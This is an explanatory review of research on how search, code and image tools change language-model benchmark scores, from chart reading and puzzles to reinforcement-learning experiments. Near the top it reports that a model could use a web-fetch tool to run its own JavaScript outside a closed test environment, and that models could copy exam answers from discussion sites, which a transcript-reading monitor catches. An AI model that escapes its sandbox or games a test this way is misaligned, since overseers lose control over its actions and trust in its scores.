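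Web access creates another problem because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocks websites known to host these discussions, has a second model read every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the model took it from such a site. It also restricts the tool that fetches web pages, because it had found in internal tests that a model could use the tool to run code and take actions as well as get information. The model could send JavaScript it had written to a public web service, which would run the code outside the test's closed environment.

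Safety filters can affect scores as much as tools do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test in which Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%. By comparison, tools raised Mythos Preview's score by less than 9 percentage points.

### When the model already has the file

Humanity's Last Exam cannot show which tool helped, because the models got search and code together. Anthropic's tests on images and documents come closer to separating the effects of the two. The model received the same file in both runs. In the run with tools, it could also run code on the file and use a command to crop images, but it had no search engine.

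Chartography has 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as survival curves and contour maps, and an answer is correct if it falls within a range that experts set for that chart. In BenchCAD, the model is given pictures of a machine part from several angles and writes code that rebuilds it. The score is the volume that the original and the copy share, divided by the total volume they fill together, so a perfect copy scores 1. GDP.pdf has 100 requests about long professional documents, and its score is the share of the graders' criteria that an answer meets. Each arrow goes from the score without tools to the score with them.

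| Model | Chartography | BenchCAD | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% → 84.2% | 0.376 → 0.675 | 82.7% → 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% → 83.0% | 0.366 → 0.821 | 83.4% → 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% → 86.2% | 0.437 → 0.843 | 85.4% → 85.1% |

The chart results are very strong evidence for the comparison claim. Moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 without tools added 6.0 points, while giving Fable 5 tools added 47.6. Opus 5, the weakest of the three without tools, scored nearly twice as high with them as Fable 5.1 did without them.

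On charts, the gain from tools also falls as the models improve, from 53.4 points for Opus 5 to 47.6 for Fable 5 and 43.6 for Fable 5.1. It falls only because the better models make fewer errors without tools. In all three cases, tools eliminated about three quarters of those errors.

On BenchCAD, by contrast, the better model got more out of the same tools. Fable 5.1 scored 0.061 higher than Fable 5 without tools and 0.168 higher with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The two scored almost the same on BenchCAD without tools, but Opus 5 scored far higher with them. Using tools well seems to be partly a separate skill, which a model's score without tools doesn't measure.

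Tools made little difference on the documents. They raised Fable 5's score by 4.4 points and Opus 5's by 2.1, and slightly lowered Fable 5.1's. This fits the idea that a person who pastes in the right document has already done most of what a tool would do.

The results for charts probably differ so much, even though the model has the chart in front of it too, because reading a value off a curve is a measurement. Cropping enlarges the relevant part, and code can measure distances that the model would otherwise estimate by eye. For the machine parts, Anthropic's explanation is that tools let the model look at what its code produces and correct it. Anthropic also found that working on images with code can be much cheaper than having the model write more reasoning text.

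### The puzzle dispute

Puzzles isolate computation better than charts do, because their rules fit in a paragraph and there is nothing to look up. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, used puzzles to test reasoning models, which write long reasoning text before they answer. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models lost their advantage over ordinary models, and the accuracy of both collapsed.

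Song, Yue and Zhang replied in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion* (2025) that the largest puzzles measured how much a model could write. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves, but DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models they tested, could write at most 64,000 tokens.

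Researchers reran Apple's four puzzles on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and on the ordinary versions of those models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. Each model had five tries at each puzzle size (3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13). The researchers tested each model answering directly, writing a Python program for an interpreter to run, and using a scratchpad, where it could save partial answers and notes and continue for up to five rounds.

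| Puzzle | Direct answer | Scratchpad | Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | No success beyond 7 disks | No success beyond 7 disks | All four models succeeded every time, up to 13 disks |
| Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) | No success beyond 7 blocks | DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with up to 11 blocks | Both reasoning models succeeded every time; the ordinary ones once or twice in five |
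| River Crossing (ferrying rival pairs over a river) | One success, at the smallest size | One success, at the smallest size | DeepSeek-R1 succeeded four times in five at every size; the others never |
| Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers) | None | None | None |

Access to Python fully corrected the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. It also corrected reasoning models' failures on Blocks World and one model's failures on River Crossing, but it did not improve results on Checker Jumping.

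Song and colleagues' own results suggest that the limit on output was not the main obstacle, at least at these sizes. Nine disks need only 511 moves, which left DeepSeek-R1 more than 100 tokens for each move, and it still failed all five times. The scratchpad, which is meant to get around the limit, didn't help with nine disks. More likely, the models made mistakes somewhere in a long run of steps.

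A fourth arrangement supports that reading. The models wrote program-like instructions and then worked through them themselves, with no interpreter. Every model failed again with nine or more disks. At that size, the models succeeded only when a separate program carried out the steps.

But all the models had the same Python interpreter, and its benefit ranged from none to very large depending on the model. On River Crossing, only DeepSeek-R1 wrote a working program. On the smallest Blocks World puzzle, the ordinary models did worse with Python. Qwen 3 solved it five times out of five without Python and twice with it, and DeepSeek-V3 went from four successes to one. These results count against the idea that access to a tool matters more than the model's quality.

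Two of the results look doubtful. Song and colleagues kept Apple's boat size for River Crossing, and in puzzles of this type a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across. DeepSeek-R1's successes with seven or more pairs can be genuine only if the boat held at least four people.

Checker Jumping looks suspicious for the opposite reason. The smallest version has three checkers of each colour on seven spaces, which allows 7!/(3! × 3!) = 140 arrangements. A simple program can search them all almost instantly. Four models had an interpreter available and still failed twenty times between them, which suggests bad programs or a problem in the set-up rather than a limit on what Python can do. The result is also poor evidence about current models, since all four date from 2024 and 2025.

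### Search and image tools, switched on separately

Most tests give the model all the tools or none. AgentVista is more informative because Su and colleagues also switched search and image tools on separately. In a typical task, the model gets photographs of a room and must work out what the new flooring will cost, so it has to recognise the floor, find the product online and do the arithmetic.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
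|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% (38 tasks) | 13.4% (28 tasks) |
| Image tools only | 20.1% (42 tasks) | 17.2% (36 tasks) |
| Search only | 26.3% (55 tasks) | 13.4% (28 tasks) |
| All | 27.3% (57 tasks) | 17.7% (37 tasks) |

Nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's gain came from search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from search alone but completed eight more tasks with image tools. Su and colleagues think the difference arises because Gemini reads images more accurately. A model that mistakes one floor for another will look up the price of the wrong product. They reviewed failed attempts by four models and found that misreading the image was the most common error for every model.

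Gemini 3 Pro with no tools also solved one more task than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with all the tools, which is weak evidence against the comparison claim. Both models are now several generations old.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Su and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, attempt every task 16 times with all tools on. When they scored one randomly chosen attempt per task, from sets of different sizes, the result ranged from 17.1% to 21.1%, even though the model and tools stayed the same. That 4-point spread is almost as large as the 4.3 points Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained from tools. Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 9.1 points is harder to attribute to chance.

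### Facts and mathematics

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems with and without tools on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of knowledge questions. With tools, the models could run code for the mathematics problems and relied almost entirely on search for the knowledge questions.

Search raised the average score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by 25.9 points. It added 4.1 points on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on multiple articles, but lowered the average on SQuAD v2 by 7.4 points. Some SQuAD questions have no answer, and Li and colleagues suggest that extra search results led models to answer them anyway. Code made little difference to mathematics scores. By their figures, the average fell by 3.3 points on GSM8K (school word problems), 2.4 on MATH (competition problems) and 0.6 on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

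Four of the eight systems show how differently the comparison claim fares on the two kinds of question:

| Model | SimpleQA, without → with tools | Omni-MATH, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8% → 39.0% | 30.8% → 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% → 73.2% | 17.4% → 17.4% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% → 60.6% | 63.8% → 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% → 40.4% | 68.4% → 60.0% |

GPT-4o with search beat the much newer GPT-5.4 without search by 27 points on factual questions, but GPT-4o with Python trailed GPT-5.4 without Python by 51 points on olympiad mathematics. People who build agents that look things up and people who work on hard mathematics could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether tools or a newer model matter more, and both could be right about their own work.

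The SimpleQA column also shows that the gain from tools shrank over three generations of OpenAI models, from 30.8 points to 9.6 and then to −5.8. GPT-5.4 still needed help, because it got more than half the questions wrong on its own. GPT-4o reached 73.2% with the search tool, so the tool was useful, and GPT-5.4 must have either searched too little or made poor use of what it found. A shrinking tool gain can therefore mean either that a model has learned to do without the tool or that it uses the tool badly.

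In Li and colleagues' test, tools raised Qwen3-8B's score on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, only from 32.2% to 33.6%. They attribute the small gain to the fact that code helps only after a model has turned the problem into a correct procedure. Training may improve that step. Lin and Xu, who had trained the same model to use Python, measured a gain of about 15 points on a different selection of Omni-MATH problems.

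Li and colleagues had also tried to remove questions that were too easy to need tools, by keeping the 500 that Qwen3-4B did worst on without them. On the SQuAD questions they kept, Qwen3-4B scored zero when software compared the wording of its answers with the official ones, but 70.2% when another model judged whether the answers were right. It had answered many of the supposedly hard questions correctly in different words, so tools could do little to improve its SQuAD results and could easily make them worse.

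### Which of the four kinds of help produced the gains

The gains from information are the easiest to explain. They are large when an answer depends on one missing fact, and they mostly disappear when the prompt already contains that fact, as with the documents in GDP.pdf. They also require the model to identify what to look for.

Computation produced the most striking single results, on the Tower of Hanoi and probably on charts. Both tasks require exactness, the first over many steps and the second in one measurement, and the models already had everything else they needed. An interpreter added almost nothing for models without special training on ordinary mathematics problems, where most of the difficulty is in finding an approach.

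The value of checking is harder to isolate, because the code tool that checks an answer can also compute it. Gemini 3 Flash's 16 attempts at each AgentVista task give a rough idea of how much checking could help. At least one attempt was correct on 51.7% of the tasks, but the model scored 30.6% when it picked the best attempt itself. A perfect checker would have added 21 points, more than twice what Gemini 3 Pro gained from all its tools. No such checker exists for most questions about photographs, but programs can do much of the checking for software and formal proofs.

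In all of these experiments the model only has to produce an answer, so none of them measures how well the model takes actions. TIDE-Bench comes closest, with a simulated shop where the model serves customers and looks up orders, stock and prices, but the tools in that task only read data and do calculations. Li and colleagues ran the task only with tools, because part of the score depends on how the model uses them.

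## What a tool call contributes when it is examined singly

When an agent calls a tool and then answers a question correctly, the model might have been right without the tool. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to say what a glove in a street-food photograph was made of. Before answering, it wrote and ran a Python program, but the program only loaded the photograph and displayed it again, which added nothing. A model with no tools got the answer right at the first attempt.

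Average scores can mislead because turning on tools changes several things at once. The instructions get longer, the model has to write requests in a fixed format, and each call adds text and often another round of reasoning. Any of these could change the score even if the tool's output were useless.

Researchers can separate these effects in several ways. They can check which questions a model answers correctly only when it has tools. They can let the model make a call but blank out the result, or show it the result and delete the call. They can also interrupt it just before and just after a call and ask for its answer each time.

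### Problems that a model solves only with tools

Guo and colleagues studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop, enlarge or measure images and to do calculations. They tested the agents on photographs, images of text, charts and mathematics problems. They compared the results with those of the same agents instructed not to write code, and with those of a separate model they had trained on much of the same material with the tool calls removed.

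The second comparison is useful because a model that has learned to rely on tools may do unusually badly without them. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a large drop in scores when a model trained to use Python could no longer run its code. Switching tools off in such a model can make them look more necessary than they are.

For DeepEyesV2, 93.2% of the problems solved with tools were also solved by at least one of the two comparisons without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures slightly favor the side without tools, which got two chances at each problem.

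Guo and colleagues also looked only at the problems on which an agent had called a tool, and compared each answer with the same agent's answer when it had no tools:

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both times | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

For DeepEyesV2, almost exactly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An average would show almost no effect, although the outcome changed on nearly a fifth of these problems. Some of those changes are probably random variation between runs.

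Thyme's mathematics results are an exception. Thyme called a tool on only 123 mathematics problems, compared with 15,175 for DeepEyesV2. On those 123 problems, tools corrected 22.0% of its answers (about 27) and turned 3.3% (about 4) from right to wrong. An agent may gain more from tools when it uses them sparingly.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined individual calls by giving a 30-billion-parameter model six image tools and making it choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3% did not change whether the model was right.

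This method compares two moments in the same run, so everything before the call is identical. It misses calls that only help later, such as a crop that makes the next measurement possible. But Liu and colleagues also built a small filter that skipped calls unlikely to help. It cut the average from 2.73 calls per question to 1.02 without lowering average accuracy, so most of the calls were unnecessary. *TACO* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after difference as a training signal, so a model gets credit for a call only if the call improved its answer.

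All this evidence comes from image questions, where the model already has the picture, and the agents in Guo and colleagues' study are small, with around 7 billion parameters. The results don't hold even for all image tasks. On Anthropic's chart test, tools more than doubled Claude Fable 5.1's score, so without tools it must have misread at least half of the charts it read correctly with them.

The share can also be higher in mathematics and research. In Lin and Xu's experiment with hard mathematics problems, the text-only model could not solve about 19% of the problems that the model with Python solved, even in 256 attempts, though extra training may explain part of that difference. *AdaVDR* (2026), which tests agents that research questions about videos, counts a call as necessary if it fetched useful information that the model could not recover without it. By that standard, 53% to 55%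 of calls were necessary.

The answer also depends on how strictly a study defines "solvable without tools". Guo and colleagues count a problem as solvable if either comparison solved it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) runs each model ten times without tools and counts a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers are right. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, that question would still count as needing a tool about 65% of the time.

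### Blanking the result or deleting the call

Guo and colleagues edited finished runs in two ways, blanking the tool's result or deleting the call, and let the model answer again. If the result is what helps, blanking it should make the answers worse, and deleting the call should not.

| DeepEyesV2's score | ChartQA (charts) | MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) |
|---|---|---|
| Call and result | 88.1% | 52.2% |
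| Call only, result blanked | 87.1% | 48.0% |
| Result only, call deleted | 80.2% | 40.2% |
| No tools | 83.3% | 48.6% |

On charts, DeepEyesV2 lost one point without the tool's result and eight without the tool call itself. Writing the code in the call may help the model in the same way as writing reasoning text, because to write a program that compares two bars, the model has to specify which bars matter.

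The scores with the call deleted are harder to interpret, because the model scored lower on both tests than it did with no tools, even though it had more information. Deleting the call must itself have lowered the scores, perhaps because a result without a call is unlike anything in the model's training. Blanking the result is a better way to measure its contribution, which was about one point on charts and four on mathematics.

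Neither edit made much difference to Thyme. But Thyme called a tool on only 255 of the real-world photographs, compared with 2,195 for DeepEyesV2, so there was much less to edit.

### The tool-use tax

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, split the gain from tools into three parts by adding one element at a time. The model first reasons in ordinary text. It then gets instructions in the style used for tool calls but no tool, then a tool that returns a dummy result, and finally the working tool. The differences between successive steps measure how much the format lowers performance, how much the calling protocol lowers it, and how much running the tool raises it.

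One study tested three models on GSM8K word problems, with a calculator as the tool. Most of the problems had irrelevant or confusing text added to them.

| Model | Ordinary text | Tool format, no tool | Dummy calculator | Working calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% |

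For Qwen3-4B, the format lowered the score by 0.6 points and the protocol lowered it by another 54.2, while running the calculator raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the protocol a tool-use tax. This tax was much smaller on HotpotQA, where the tools searched and read text, and the net loss was 0.6 to 2.5 points.

The loss attributed to the protocol is probably overstated, because a calculator that returns a dummy result is worse than no calculator. The model has to notice that the result is useless and start again. This inflates the protocol's loss and the working tool's benefit by the same amount, so the net loss is unaffected. Comparing the working calculator with the tool format alone avoids the problem. By that measure, the calculator lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 32.8 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 10.2 and Qwen3-32B's by only 2.8. Most of Qwen3-32B's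 loss came from the format.

The tax seems to occur even without distracting text in the input, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a problem that appears when such text is there. In their results, all three models lost slightly more on the original problems than they did on average. On those original problems, GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 93.2% in ordinary text and 75.4% with the calculator.

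A more likely cause is that the models stopped too soon. In most of the two Qwen models' failures, the agent had made too few successful calculations to reach the answer. When Zhang and colleagues added software that could make Qwen3-4B take another step before finishing, its score on a separate set of problems rose from 50.6% to 69.1%, still well below its score in ordinary text.

Even a perfect tool did not remove the loss for every model. In one version, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the problem, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, still lower than it scored with no calculator.

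With the working calculator, the models solved many problems they had failed with the dummy one, but they had already solved 90% to 95% of these in ordinary text. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini had solved only 56% of such questions in ordinary text, so more of the tool's benefit was new, although this result is based on 57 questions.

Having a tool available can lower a model's score even when the model doesn't call it. In Paturi and colleagues' test with unneeded tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence to its instructions raised the score to 64.4%. Two other models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost almost nothing,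 so having tools doesn't inevitably cause this drop.

### Correct answers with weaker reasoning

A tool can also change how a model reaches a correct answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They gave 1,000 of these problems to seven models with and without a code interpreter. When the final answers were correct, another model, GPT-5, compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors in its reasoning.

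Megagon Labs, which employs the authors, says in a summary that the work was accepted at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. It also reports the two main results: tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but solutions written without tools won up to 41.5% more often. These figures come from different models.

| Model | Correct answers, without → with code | Comparisons won by the solution with code |
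|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 41.4% |

The gain of 19.3 points is o4-mini's, and the judge rated that model's solutions with and without code about equally. The 41.5% figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions without code won 58.6% of comparisons, while those with code won 41.4%. Code also lowered that model's accuracy. The two models whose accuracy rose most with code were the only two whose reasoning the judge did not rate worse with it. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that large gains in accuracy come with worse reasoning.

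Two other measures suggest some harm. With code, all seven models left out a larger share of the steps in the reference solution, by 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points. A separate model trained to check individual steps gave six of the seven lower scores with code, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 77.9% to 57.8%. Both measures are imperfect, because a valid solution can use different steps from the reference, and the step checker scored GPT-5 below much weaker models.

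Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as most suspicious. In just over half, the model had used code in place of an argument. In one example, a model looks for the smallest value of an expression by trying many numbers. This may find the right value, which is all some people need, but it doesn't prove that no smaller one exists.

Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning, as rated by the judge, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on examples of better reasoning avoided that trade-off, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

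### Six models reading the same medical records

Getting the right information does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested this by changing a fact in a cancer patient's records and checking whether the model's treatment recommendations changed accordingly. The model scored 1 for a correct change, 0.5 for acknowledging the new fact without changing its recommendations, and 0 for no change.

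In one experiment, the altered fact was whether the patient had already had surgery. Six models first received the records in the prompt. They then worked as agents, starting with no records and using a tool to read sections such as diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results. All six averaged seven or eight calls per case and looked up the procedures at similar rates.

Five of the six models scored higher with the tool, and their gains ranged from 2.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 20.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 5% with and without it. It retrieved the same sections as the others, so lack of access to the information did not hold it back. It did better with the tool in nine cases, but losses in other cases cancelled those gains.

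The five improvements did not depend on new information from the tool, because the prompt already contained the records. Reading a long file section by section may have made the altered fact easier to notice. Turk points out that the instructions and the amount of text shown at a time also changed, so the tool may not explain all of the improvement.

The scores are poor evidence of how well these models would treat patients. Medical professionals who reviewed a sample found that 29 of 49 cases with altered surgery histories made no medical sense. For example, one part of a file could still imply an operation that another part no longer listed. A model that kept its recommendation in such a case may have been right. Turk regards the GPT-5.4 result as consistent with a failure to respond to new facts, but not as proof of one.

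### When a tool contradicts the model's memory

A tool's result may also be wrong. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists outdated data and badly formed requests among the causes. If a deterministic tool looks up the wrong person's birthplace, it will return the same wrong answer every time.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked small open models 542 factual questions, first from memory and then with a tool result that the researchers had chosen. This meant they knew whether the model's memory and the tool were right in each case. The four models trained to follow instructions behaved like this:

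| Memory | Tool result | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept their correct answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Adopted the correct result in 86.0% to 93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's error in 78.4% to 86.0% |

The models mostly copied the tool's result, whether it was right or wrong. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong results and found none that mentioned a disagreement.

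Copying the tool's answer is often sensible for small models like these. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only about 30% of the questions correctly from memory, so it would do better by always copying any tool that is right more often than that. A model that is right 95% of the time would benefit from the same policy only if the tool were right more than 95% of the time. The small models lack a way to tell which source to trust in a particular case.

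Warning Llama in the prompt that the tool might be unreliable did not teach it to tell correct results from incorrect ones. It kept 13 percentage points more of its correct answers but followed correct tool results 7 points less often. Further training helped two of the four models keep more correct answers without making them ignore correct tool results. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model still gave up its correct answer about four times out of five.

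Part of the effect comes from how the information is presented. When the same wrong value appeared as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 percentage points less often. Much of this drop occurred because the model relied less on supplied values in general, since it also followed correct values 25 points less often.

A false tool report can even lead a model to doubt that an object is visible in an image. Liu and colleagues showed a model images containing a known object, along with a text report from a supposed object detector. When the report matched the image, the model gave a 99% probability that the object was visible. With a false report that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 14%. An instruction to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised it only to 46%.

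Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found similar deference to a predictive tool. Their agent sorted research papers into 40 subjects with the help of a separate neural network, and its answers matched the network's at least 97.6% of the time. Agreement rose from about 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. The prompt told the agents to consult the tool, and copying it was more accurate than the model's unaided judgement. But the agent still followed the network on one group of papers where the network was right 71% of the time and looking up the subjects of related papers would have been right 81% of the time.

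### From worked examples to training

Many early tool-using systems relied on a few worked examples in the prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in 342 experiments, using search or a calculator, and found that models with tools generally did no better than the same models without them. A method without tools had the best average score in ten of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

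Earlier papers had reported more consistent gains from tools, partly because they often made the model without tools follow a format designed for tool use. Jacovi and colleagues also let that model reason in ordinary text. They expected tools to help most with obscure names and difficult calculations, but found no such pattern. Most mistakes followed a bad request to the tool rather than a bad result from it. Jacovi (2024) later reported in a summary, *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, that some methods cost ten times as much as using no tools, and suggested that training models to use tools was more promising.

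That prediction has held up well in mathematics. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) trained two open models to use Python and then tested each with and without it, which separates the effect of the tool from that of the training. On five sets of competition problems, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 67.1% before training. After training, it scored 72.8% without Python and 81.9% with it, a gain of 5.7 points without the tool and another 9.1 with it. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points without the tool and another 10.5 with it.

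Training can also make individual calls more useful. When *AdaVDR* gave more weight in training to information the model could not supply itself, the share of necessary calls rose from 54.6% to 76.2% on one set of video questions and from 53.2% to 74.5% on another.

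## Training experiments: which benefits of tools a model can absorb

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* found that training two models to use Python also improved their answers without it. Some of the tool's benefit may therefore end up in the weights. If training could move all of it there, tools would matter mainly while a model is learning. Several groups have investigated this by testing models with and without tools at many points during training.

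### How a tool call earns credit

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts. A common version works like this:

1. The model attempts the same question several times, say eight, and calls tools in some of the attempts.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a score of 1 or 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
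4. It adjusts the weights so that what the model wrote in above-average attempts becomes likelier, and what it wrote in below-average attempts becomes less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Nobody tells the model when to call a tool, but calls that tend to appear in successful attempts become more common. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), working calls in the number game Countdown rose from fewer than one per attempt to about one as accuracy improved.

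This kind of training can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) applied it to questions about medical images. A model trained with tools but without earlier practice in calling them scored 31.3%, below the 33.3% of a model trained without tools. A model trained only on examples of tool calls, without reinforcement learning, scored 37.4%.

### An agent that stopped using its tool

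In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter vision model that could already zoom in on parts of an image. The training used 1,200 questions about how objects in photographs are arranged in space, such as which object a man is facing. On a test of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. The share of attempts in which the model zoomed fell from about 20% to 2%, although the scoring did not penalise zooming. An otherwise identical model that could not zoom during training or testing reached 58.1%.

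Kim and colleagues interpret the zooming as scaffolding. They think it helped the agent explore early on, and that the agent kept what it learned after it stopped zooming.

A gap of 1.1 points is too small to support that. Each agent appears to have been trained only once, so the gap could be ordinary variation between training runs. The agent also used the zoom tool in about 2% of attempts. If just over half of those zooms corrected a wrong answer, they would account for the whole gap.

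Their better evidence comes from runs with an extra term in the training objective, which rewarded the model for spreading probability over more tokens whenever its choices became too predictable.

| Training | Accuracy | Attempts with zooming at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | about 2% |
| Ordinary, no zoom available | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for zooming | 59.9% | 100% |
| Variety encouraged | 62.9% | about 3% |
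| Variety encouraged, no zoom available | 57.8% | 0% |

With variety encouraged, the gap between having the tool and not having it grew to 5.1 points. If the agent zoomed as rarely in the test as in training, the 3% of attempts that still used zooming could account for at most about three of those points. Encouraging variety for only the first 60 of 100 training steps still gave 62.5%, which fits the idea that early exploration matters. The bonus for zooming did little, probably because the agent kept looking at the same places. It made about three times as many crops, but crops of the same image overlapped as much as before.

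The scaffolding idea is plausible given these numbers, but both agents without the zoom started from a model that had learned to rely on zooming, so the ban took away a method they already used. A model that had never learned to zoom would have been a fairer control.

### Four ways a tool can change an answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to that control in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two vision models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, trained copies without it, and tested all of them without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it; Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%. They found no scaffolding, meaning that training with the tool gave no measurable benefit once it was removed. These tests mostly involved finding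 small details, so the tool might still help a model learn about spatial relations, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

Ma and colleagues also tested each model at 21 points in training, with and without the tool, and sorted every change in the answers:

| Effect of making the tool available | Model called the tool | Model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | Call gain | Schema gain |
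| Right answer became wrong | Call harm | Schema harm |

The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt. The tool gain is the two gains minus the two harms.

The harms were large at first. When the researchers showed the models the description but refused to run the tool, Qwen2.5-VL's score dropped from 48.4% to 42.6% and Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 40.0%. Training mostly reduced such harms. Qwen2.5-VL became less distracted by the description, and Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already trained it on this tool, made fewer damaging calls. But call gain levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL after an early rise and fell throughout training in Qwen3-VL.

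Part of that fall is arithmetic, because

call gain = P(wrong without the tool) × P(calls it, when wrong) × P(right after calling, when wrong).

Qwen3-VL's error rate without the tool fell from 47.0% to 31.9%. Its call gain would therefore have fallen by about a third even if it had used the tool as well as before. But neither model got much better at using the tool on the questions it still got wrong without it. The researchers examined 100 such failures in which Qwen2.5-VL had not called the tool and judged that it should have called it in 82. In 99 failures where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong area in 52 and cropped the right area but still answered wrongly in 37.

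Ma and colleagues say that improvement visible without the tool makes up over 70% of what the models learned. That figure adds up the size of every change during training, up or down, so it does not mean that 70% of the final improvement came from the model. The comparison with copies trained without a tool is simpler. Training Qwen2.5-VL with this tool raised its score by 15 points, but training without it raised the score just as much, so a developer who ran only the first could easily credit the tool by mistake.

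### Computation the model could have done itself

Software shrinks a photograph to a limited number of pixels before a vision model receives it, but a tool can work on the original. When a model needs a tool to read a street sign, the letters may have been legible in the smaller image and the model failed to read them. Or the shrinking may have made them illegible, and the tool supplied detail the model never received.

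Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, devised a test that separates these cases. It uses questions that a model got wrong alone and right once it had the tool's output:

1. Shrink the image exactly as the model's own software does.
2. Enlarge it again, which restores the size but not the lost detail.
3. Run the tool on this degraded copy and give the model the output.
4. If the model now answers correctly, the gain is computation-bound, because the evidence was in the model's input all along. Otherwise the model needed information that it didn't have.

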